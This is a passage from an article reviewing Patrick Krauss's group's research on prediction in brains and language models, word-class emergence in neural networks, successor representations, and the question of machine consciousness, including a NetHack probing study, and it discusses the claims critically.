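A harder problem is that predictable and unpredictable nouns follow different words. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, studied a related method that uses a numerical description of a word to estimate the brain activity before it. Other researchers had taken its success as a sign that the brain activates words in advance. Schönmann and colleagues found the same effect in MEG recordings, but also found it when they replaced the brain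 activity with the sound of the speech or with descriptions of the earlier words, neither of which can predict anything. The method still works because neighbouring words are related. For example, "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so knowing the later word helps to reconstruct the earlier one. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) had also concluded that brain activity before a word doesn't show that the brain activates the word in advance.

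Krauss's group compared average responses instead of using this method, so the criticism doesn't refute its results. But the same explanation could apply to them, since a difference just before a predictable noun could be the brain's response to the words that made the noun predictable.

In their other paper on the same listeners, Kölbl and colleagues are more careful than the press release. They found activity before nouns but not before verbs. They want readers to interpret such effects "cautiously" and list the structure of the language and the method itself among the possible causes. They also distinguish this activity from predictive coding in the strict sense, in which the brain's responses signal errors in its predictions. Krauss and Schilling apply that theory to tinnitus.

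The claim in *The Predictive Brain* to be the first demonstration of these effects in natural speech is also doubtful, because *Tracking Naturalistic Linguistic Predictions with Deep Neural Language Models* (2019) had already reported an N400-like response to unpredictable words in a continuous story. The Erlangen study's contribution is combining EEG and MEG.

Krauss said in the release that the brain and language models increasingly appear to organise language internally in a comparable way. But the study used only the probabilities that the models produced, so it provides little evidence about their internal organisation. Schilling was more cautious in the same release, saying that similar results don't automatically mean that brains and models work in the same way, though they may follow similar principles.

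The group's other paper gives a reason for his caution. The group also ran the audiobook's text through Llama 3.2, which predicted nouns much better than adjectives or proper names. The listeners' EEG showed about equally strong activity before all three, so the group suggested that the brain's mechanism might differ from the model's. Prediction also may not be the main reason for the similarities that other researchers have found. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) examined how the layers of a model line up with brain activity over time, and found that the predictability of words could not by itself explain the match.

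### A network trained on one novel

The group's main evidence that prediction can produce grammar comes from a much smaller network. In *Word class representations spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Surendra, Schilling and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent network to predict the next word from the previous nine in *Gut gegen Nordwind*, a German novel of about 40,000 words by Daniel Glattauer. They trained the network on the first seven chapters and tested it on the last two.

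They then examined its activity layer by layer. Each sequence of nine words produces a pattern of activity, which they treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. They labelled each point with the class of the tenth word, which the network had not seen, and measured how well the classes separated:

GDV = (average distance within classes − average distance between classes) / √D

GDV stands for generalized discrimination value, and D is the number of dimensions. The researchers first rescale the activity so that every dimension counts equally. A value of 0 means the classes overlap completely, and −1 means they are very clearly separated. The points looked random in the first layer but formed clear clusters by the last, so the network had sorted the sequences by the kind of word likely to come next.

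Surendra and colleagues do not report how often the network predicted the right word. In a press release on a later version of the work, FAU's *Study: AI learns grammar rules through reading* (2025), Krauss speaks only of "a remarkably high number of cases". Without a percentage, or a comparison with a simple method such as always guessing the most common word, readers cannot judge how well the network predicted. The later version, a book chapter by Krauß, Surendra and colleagues (2025), extends the claim from word classes to rules of syntax. According to FAU, a second network gave similar results with the English text of Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

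The basic finding predates the group's work. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in simple sentences such as "dog chases cat". *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (2019) recounts that the network learned to separate nouns from verbs, but that Elman's languages were tiny. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) gives the usual explanation for such results. A network predicts better if it recognises which words behave alike, and its limited number of units forces it to group them.

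Surendra and colleagues infer from their experiment that word classes need not be innate. This is a weaker answer than it first seems to the argument that children hear too little language. The novel has fewer words than many small children hear in a week, but the network received each word as a list of 384 numbers from a ready-made software library. Such lists place words that occur in similar contexts close together, so they already contain much of the information about word classes.

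In the group's own analysis of Llama, such lists for single words already clustered by the class of the following word, before the model had taken any context into account. In the experiment with the novel, the network also had to produce the list for the tenth word. If the lists for nouns resemble one another, a network that predicts them well will almost inevitably group its activity by word class.

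Even a network that had learned word classes entirely from the novel would show only that such learning is possible. Children might learn them differently, perhaps with inherited help. They also learn from speech, surrounded by people and objects. *Emergence of Linguistic Representations in ANNs* (2026) finds sounds, meanings and syntax represented in artificial networks, but notes that the mechanisms of language acquisition remain poorly understood. Universal grammar also covers much more than word classes, so a network that learns them leaves most of the theory untested.

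The best reply is that Chomsky's argument is about what is possible. If his claim is that nobody could learn word classes from language alone, one working example refutes it, however children actually learn. Other researchers have found that recurrent networks trained on speech addressed to children under three also learn grammatical features, so the choice of a novel is not a decisive weakness. Surendra and colleagues conclude that language acquisition relies on both innate mechanisms and statistical learning, which is easier to defend than FAU's statement that the experiment corroborates the theory of cognitive linguistics.

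### Successor representations and cognitive maps

The word-class experiment grew out of Krauss's work on cognitive maps with Paul Stoewer, a colleague in the CCN Group. A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places relate to one another, and some neuroscientists think the brain uses similar maps for ideas and words. Stoewer and Krauss built their maps from successor representations, a technique from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

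A successor representation describes each state by the states that are likely to follow it. A state can be a place in a room or a word in a sentence. Let P be the table of probabilities for moving from any state to any other in one step. The table for two steps is then P², for three steps P³, and so on. The successor representation M adds them all up, but gives less weight to later steps:

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

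I is the identity matrix, which counts the present state once. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far into the future the representation extends.

Suppose there are only two states, A and B, which always alternate, and γ is 0.5. Starting from A, the system is in A now, after two steps, after four steps and so on, so the entry for A is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …, or about 1.33. The system is in B after one step, three steps and so on, so the entry for B is 0.5 + 0.125 + …, or about 0.67.

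| Start | Discounted visits to A | Discounted visits to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Each row describes one state. Neighbouring places in a room lead to much the same places, so their rows are similar, and plotting the rows as points gives something like a map of the room. In the same way, words that tend to have similar continuations end up close together.

In *Neural Network based Successor Representations of Space and Language* (2022), Stoewer and his co-authors trained networks on a simulated room, a maze and an artificial language with 40 words in five classes. The network received no information about the classes, but the words clustered by class, as expected in a language whose grammar lets words of the same class appear in the same positions. The words formed clear clusters even when the researchers used only next-word probabilities. Later papers with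 Stoewer, from 2022 and 2023, applied the method to word meanings and to maps that combine several kinds of information.

The group has since moved to real text. In *Word Class Representations Spontaneously Emerge from Successor Representations Trained on Natural Language*, Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2026) trained a deep network on 103 million words of Wikipedia text, counting punctuation marks, with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. The network learned to predict which words would follow over several distances. Nouns, verbs and adjectives separated well enough for a clustering program to find them without labels, and smaller groups appeared within each class.

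The word classes were clearest when the network predicted only a short way ahead. At longer distances, its representations reflected more of the context and meaning. This fits the formula, because a small γ gives the next word by far the most weight after the present one. Word class seems to depend mainly on a word's immediate neighbours, which ordinary next-word prediction already captures. Successor representations may therefore offer more of an advantage for studying meaning than for studying grammar.

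### Grammatical constructions

Cognitive linguists study larger patterns as well as word classes. In "She baked him a cake", the word order shows that he is meant to receive the cake, although the verb "bake" does not imply giving. Linguists call such a pattern an argument structure construction. If constructions are the basic units of grammar, both brains and language models should distinguish them.

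Krauss and his colleagues first studied a small recurrent network trained to predict words. Sentences with four different constructions formed separate clusters in every hidden layer, most clearly in the last. They have also studied how BERT represents verbs with particles, such as "give up", and reported from EEG recordings that the brain processes different types of these verbs differently. *Publications* also lists a 2025 preprint that takes a nonlinear perspective on how language models internally represent the refusal of a request.

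Brain recordings for argument structure constructions came next. The conference paper *Neural Signatures of Argument Structure Constructions* (Ramezani, Schilling and Krauss, 2025) reported distinct EEG patterns for different constructions in 12 native English speakers. *Convergent Representations of Linguistic Constructions in Human and Artificial Neural Systems* (Ramezani, Kinfe and colleagues, 2026), published in *Frontiers in Language Sciences*, then used the results from the models to predict when and how the differences should appear in the brain. Ten native English speakers listened to 200 artificially produced sentences while the researchers recorded their EEG. The paper concludes that the representations in brains and networks converge.

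The predictions were derived from the models first, so the brain data could have contradicted them. This makes the study a better test than a search for similarities afterwards. But it had only ten listeners, and it used artificial sentences instead of the natural speech that is the main strength of the audiobook method. Different constructions also usually put nouns, verbs and prepositions in a different order, so a brain or a network could tell the sentences apart by word order alone, without representing what each construction means.

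## Books, public talks and the question of conscious machines

Krauss's work on hearing and language relies on the idea that brain research and artificial intelligence can each explain what the other studies. In talks since 2019 he has asked whether the two fields are "two sides of the same coin". The description of the English edition of his book, *Artificial Intelligence and Brain Research* (2024), states that they are.

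In the German original, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Hirnforschung* (2023), Krauss describes how AI and brain research contribute to each other. Brain researchers use AI to analyse data and, more importantly, as a model of how the brain works. Brain research in turn gives AI researchers design principles and methods for decoding what a network represents internally. Krauss traces both fields to the cognitive revolution of the mid-20th century, when psychologists, linguists and computer scientists began to study the mind as a processor of information. The fields later drifted apart, and he expects them to merge again.

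The book compares the brain with a computer because the two perform similar functions, though Krauss doesn't claim that the brain is a computer. He points out the basic difference that a computer stores and processes information in separate parts, while neurons do both. The comparison rests on computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, and functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what it does and not on what it is made of. Functionalism matters most for the late chapter in which Krauss asks whether machines could be conscious.

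There is little evidence of how the book was received. In *Computing Reviews* in May 2025, J. Arul called Krauss's book "well-written" and recommended it to anyone interested in the challenges and future of AI, but this comes from a single line that a bookseller quotes as an advertisement.

Krauss has also argued in the press for combining the fields. *Popular Science Articles* lists a guest article in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* of 7 April 2024, whose title translates as "Brain versus computer: how AI will get even better". In February 2025 he and Schilling published an essay in the magazine *Forschung & Lehre* on AI and interdisciplinary research and teaching, a month after their essay with Metzner in *Physik Journal*. One practical argument for the exchange is saving energy. According to FAU's *How brain research is helping artificial intelligence*, training systems such as ChatGPT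 takes enormous amounts of energy, and AI that worked more like a brain would need much less.

### The 2020 paper with Andreas Maier

Before the book appeared, Krauss had written *Will we ever have Conscious Machines?* with Andreas Maier, the head of the Pattern Recognition Lab. Krauss and Maier (2020) start from the problem that nobody can observe consciousness from outside. They illustrate it with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by looking up the replies. People outside wrongly conclude that someone in the room understands Chinese.

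They then review the main philosophical positions. Dualists hold that the mind is not physical, and epiphenomenalists hold that it has no effect on the physical world. Mysterians think science can't explain consciousness, while eliminativists think a theory of the mind can do without it. Strong reductionists try to build consciousness out of simpler functional processes. Krauss and Maier place their own models in this tradition.

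They criticize philosophy because thought alone can't reveal what happens inside the Chinese Room. Neuroscientists can measure what happens inside a brain, but EEG and brain scans are far too coarse to follow its roughly 86 billion neurons. In an artificial network, researchers can read every value exactly. This is the paper's best argument for using machine learning, and it holds even if no network ever becomes conscious.

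The two leading scientific theories of consciousness are global workspace theory and integrated information theory. In the first, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene developed, information becomes conscious when many brain processes can use it at once. In the second, by Giulio Tononi, consciousness is integrated information, a measure of how far a system as a whole is more than its parts. Krauss and Maier also discuss Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's proposal that the brain is a quantum computer, and the objection that a warm, wet brain would destroy the necessary quantum states.

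They give most weight to the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whom they think other researchers have neglected because he first published his theory in a popular book. He distinguishes three levels:

- The protoself registers the state of the body and reacts automatically, without consciousness.
- Core consciousness is the basic sense of a self that something is affecting here and now. It needs no language and doesn't last long enough for complex plans.
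- Extended consciousness adds memory, language and planning, and with them a self that has a past and a future.

Damasio also separates emotions from feelings. An emotion is a direct signal that the body's state is good or bad, and a feeling arises when the brain relates that signal to its picture of the world. In a robot, a falling battery level could serve as an emotion. To have something like a feeling, the robot would need to represent how the things around it affect its battery. Krauss and Maier favour the theory because it describes a mechanism that a programmer could, in principle, implement in full.

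### Eight architectures

In the journal version of *Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?*, Krauss and Maier (2020) compare eight network designs, labelled A to H, to see how close machine learning had come to a conscious machine. In the table, *h* is the internal state of the system that controls the body, and *w* is the state of its world model, which represents its surroundings.

| Design | What it can do | What it lacks |
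|---|---|---|
| A | Turn an input into an output, after training on labelled examples | Memory, reward, world model |
| B | Feed *h* back, so that the past affects the present | Reward, world model |
| C | Learn from rewards, the counterpart of emotions | World model |
| D | Use *w* to predict the next input from its own action | Rewards, link between *w* and *h* |
| E | Combine the rewards of C with the world model of D | Link between *w* and *h* |
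| F | Also predict rewards from *w* and the chosen action | Link between *w* and *h* |
| G | Link *w* and *h*, with a "feeling" that drives the training | Memory, language, planning |
| H | Add memory and other extended functions to G | Details of those functions |

Designs A to C have no world model, so they can't represent themselves as part of the world. Even so, networks of type C have learned to play computer games and Go at a human level. Designs D to F have a world model, but it doesn't include the agent's own state.

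If *w* and *h* had trainable connections in both directions, F would become a model that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1990. The world model could then include the agent, and the agent's behaviour could depend on its place in that world. In 1991, Schmidhuber reported evidence of self-awareness in such a system. Krauss and Maier cite his claim as one end of a range of opinion from "generally impossible" to "has already been done".

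In their reading of Damasio, the connection alone is not enough. Design G therefore has an additional training loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible, and this loss is low when the system can recover an image of itself from its world model. A simple version, which is not from the paper, would be:

L = ‖h − f(w)‖²

Here f is a trainable function that estimates the agent's state from the world model, so L is zero when the estimate is perfect. Krauss and Maier interpret their loss as a "desire to exist in the world". Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" becomes "I feel, therefore I am".

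The preprint's abstract concludes that researchers had already devised "many important algorithmic steps" towards machines with core consciousness, but still had to discover many more techniques for human-level intelligence. The journal version, from December 2020, omits the point about human-level intelligence from its abstract, but its text still states that no machine-learning model of the time matched extended consciousness and that there was a long way to go.

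### Does the right organisation suffice?

Krauss and Maier look for a represented self because, they write, "all theories of consciousness require at least experiencing the self". This is doubtful, because in global workspace theory a patch of red becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available, whether or not the person has any thought of a self. If such experiences exist, a search for self-models would miss them.

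The "feeling" in design G is also less than a desire. A training loss is a tool for adjusting a network's connections, and the finished network can run without it, so it isn't clear what in that network would want anything. A program whose only internal state is a battery level could also easily bring the loss L to zero by copying that number into its world model, and hardly anyone would call it conscious. A defender of the model could require a much richer body and world, but would then have to explain how rich they must be.

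Both problems rest on the premise that the right functional organisation produces consciousness, whatever the system is made of. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) calls this "strictly an assumption", and Krauss and Maier come close to agreeing. They accept that even matching a brain's computations and behaviour would not establish "beyond any doubts" that a machine is conscious.

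The philosopher David Chalmers has given probably the best-known argument for the premise. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person would go on behaving normally and describing the same experiences, so it would be strange if those experiences were fading away. The argument makes functionalism plausible, but it concerns a complete functional copy of a brain, so it gives little support to a design with a handful of components.

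Integrated information theory leads to the opposite view. In *Proust among the Machines* (2019), the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a leading supporter of the theory, contrasts it with global workspace theory, which he associates with the assumption that truly intelligent machines will be conscious. Under integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, not on the program it runs. An ordinary computer could therefore simulate a whole brain and have almost no consciousness, because its circuits are much less integrated than the brain they simulate.

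Krauss and Maier think the two theories are compatible because both require strong interconnection, and they suggest that trainable links between *w* and *h* amount to integrated information. But those links exist in software, while Tononi's theory is about the connections in the hardware. A better reply is that engineers could build the links into chips wired like the network, which the theory doesn't rule out. Critics can also reject the theory.

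Other critics tie consciousness to living bodies. Dror, Bergerbest and Salti (2025) review several versions of this objection in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who builds on Searle, doubts that anyone can separate the functions behind consciousness from the biological processes that carry them out. Dean Buonomano argues that consciousness unfolds in continuous time, while a digital computer works in separate steps and can pause without affecting the result. Milinković and Aru emphasise that the brain's structure and activity constantly reshape each other at every scale, from molecules to whole networks.

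This objection is awkward for Krauss and Maier because Damasio's theory partly supports it. In his theory, feelings serve to keep an organism alive, and a game-playing agent has no life to preserve. Dror and colleagues reply that self-maintenance may be what matters, and that a system could maintain itself without living tissue. They define a self-maintaining individual by how it preserves information about itself over time and stays partly independent of its environment. A robot that had to keep its internal variables within safe limits would come closer to this definition than today's chatbots do. Their reply shows that the objection needn't exclude all machines, but it also implies that the 2020 designs lack something important.

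Researchers remain divided. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, of whom 25% expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70% by 2100. He also lists prominent sceptics, including Seth, Searle and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

### The probing experiment

Four years after the paper with Maier, Krauss's group tested a small part of the idea. In *Probing for Consciousness in Machines*, Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues asked whether an agent that learns a computer game also develops models of the world and of itself. The preprint appeared in November 2024 and the journal version in August 2025.

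The agent had to find a staircase in a room of 15 × 15 squares in a simplified version of the game NetHack. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the staircase, lost 0.001 for each step, and could take at most 300 steps. The starting point and the staircase were in random places. Some rooms had three monsters, some had 15 invisible traps that moved the agent to a random square, and the hardest, called "ultimate", had both and was dark.

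The researchers trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes successful actions more likely but limits how much the agent's behaviour changes at each update. They then recorded each trained agent's network activity and the agent's position 230,000 times. They used 200,000 of these records to train probes, small classifiers trained to predict the position from the activity, and the other 30,000 to test them.

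In the first experiment, the agent had no memory and saw the whole map as well as a close-up of its surroundings. The probes found the right square up to 35% of the time in the ultimate room, but about 9% of the time in the room with traps. The map showed the agent's position in both cases, so the scores depend heavily on how easily a probe can extract the information, not only on whether the network contains it.

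For the later experiments, the researchers added a long short-term memory unit and showed the agent only the squares around it. They left out positions near the edge, where a visible wall would give away the location. The most accurate probes had three layers and read the unit's cell state, its longer-term memory:

| Room | Correct with a 5 × 5 view | Correct with a 3 × 3 view |
|---|---|---|
| Random start and goal only | 37.4% | 59.7% |
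| Monsters | 67.4% | 54.7% |
| Traps | 47.3% | 36.3% |
| Ultimate | 30.4% | 30.4% |

Immertreu and colleagues report that all the results were above chance but don't give the chance level as a number. A random guess among all 225 squares would be right 0.4% of the time. A fair baseline would be higher, because an agent visits some squares more than others and a probe could improve its score by always predicting the most visited ones. But uneven visits alone are unlikely to explain scores of 50% or 60%.

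A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison with untrained networks. As in reservoir computing, a trained readout can recover past inputs even from a network with random connections. Without this comparison, nobody can tell how much of the positional information came from learning the game. The paper's small margins of error come from retraining the probes, not the agents, so differences between rooms might reflect quirks of individual agents. That could explain why the smaller view gave much better results in the simplest room and worse ones with monsters or traps.

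Even perfect accuracy would not demonstrate a self-model, because the agent might not use the position stored in its activity. To show that it does, researchers would have to change the relevant activity and see whether the agent then moves as if it were somewhere else. Immertreu and colleagues propose this test for future work. An earlier study had already used the approach on a network trained on the board game Othello.

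Position is also the wrong kind of information for Damasio's self-model, which starts from the internal state of the body. The researchers had removed the part of the network that processes NetHack's status line, which shows the character's health, so the agent had almost nothing resembling a body to represent. Immertreu and colleagues recommend adding such inputs and acknowledge that future research still has to separate self-models from world models. Yet they write in their abstract that the agent "can form rudimentary world and self models". Dror and colleagues are right to urge caution. They accept the results as evidence of "structural precursors" but not of consciousness or a full self-model, and even that is a generous reading of results that lack an untrained control.

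### Public talks and changes in his position

Krauss has spoken publicly about machine consciousness since 2019, when he asked at Erlangen's Long Night of Sciences whether computers could ever become conscious. *Talks and presentations* lists further talks for engineering students in 2020, at a humanities festival in 2021 and at an adult education centre in 2022, and a guest lecture at FAU in 2025. In July 2021 he and Maier wrote the cover story of *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, the German edition of *Scientific American*. FAU's *Patrick Krauss’ and Andreas Maier’s “Spektrum der Wissenschaften” Article featured on Cover* describes it as a summary for lay readers of their 2020 paper *Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?* French and Spanish magazines also ran versions of the article. The journal's page for the paper shows about 31,300 views and 39 citations.

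His published position has become more cautious, though he still works with Damasio's theory. In 2020 he and Maier wrote that there were network architectures "from which base consciousness could emerge". In 2025 he and his co-authors described the structures they were looking for as necessary but not sufficient, and their findings as "simulations or functional analogs of conscious processes, not consciousness itself". They also treated intelligence and consciousness as separate, whereas the 2020 preprint went from core consciousness to human-level intelligence in consecutive sentences. They allowed for "selfless" forms of consciousness, which weakens the earlier premise that every theory requires a self. The change may not be Krauss's alone, since Immertreu was first author of the 2025 paper and peer reviewers may have asked for some of the caveats.

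In their 2020 paper, Krauss and Maier thought that the "true challenge" for a conscious machine would be getting people and society to accept it as conscious. In 2026, Krauss co-authored a survey on how different disciplines see AI consciousness.

He has said less about the risks of AI. In the book he discusses the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. He explains that the pause was meant to prevent a possible loss of control, but he doesn't take a side in that passage. In 2020 he and Maier recommended testing systems that develop towards extended consciousness only in a contained environment. They also considered it problematic to tamper with a conscious machine's memories and feelings, and called for agreement on ethics and standards for AI "soon".

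In the 2025 paper, Immertreu and colleagues link consciousness to AI safety more directly. They argue that an AI without awareness can affect the world but can't be "friendly or evil", and that research on AI consciousness is therefore vital for judging the risks. The first claim may be right about moral blame, but the second doesn't follow, because a system can pursue a harmful goal whether or not it experiences anything.
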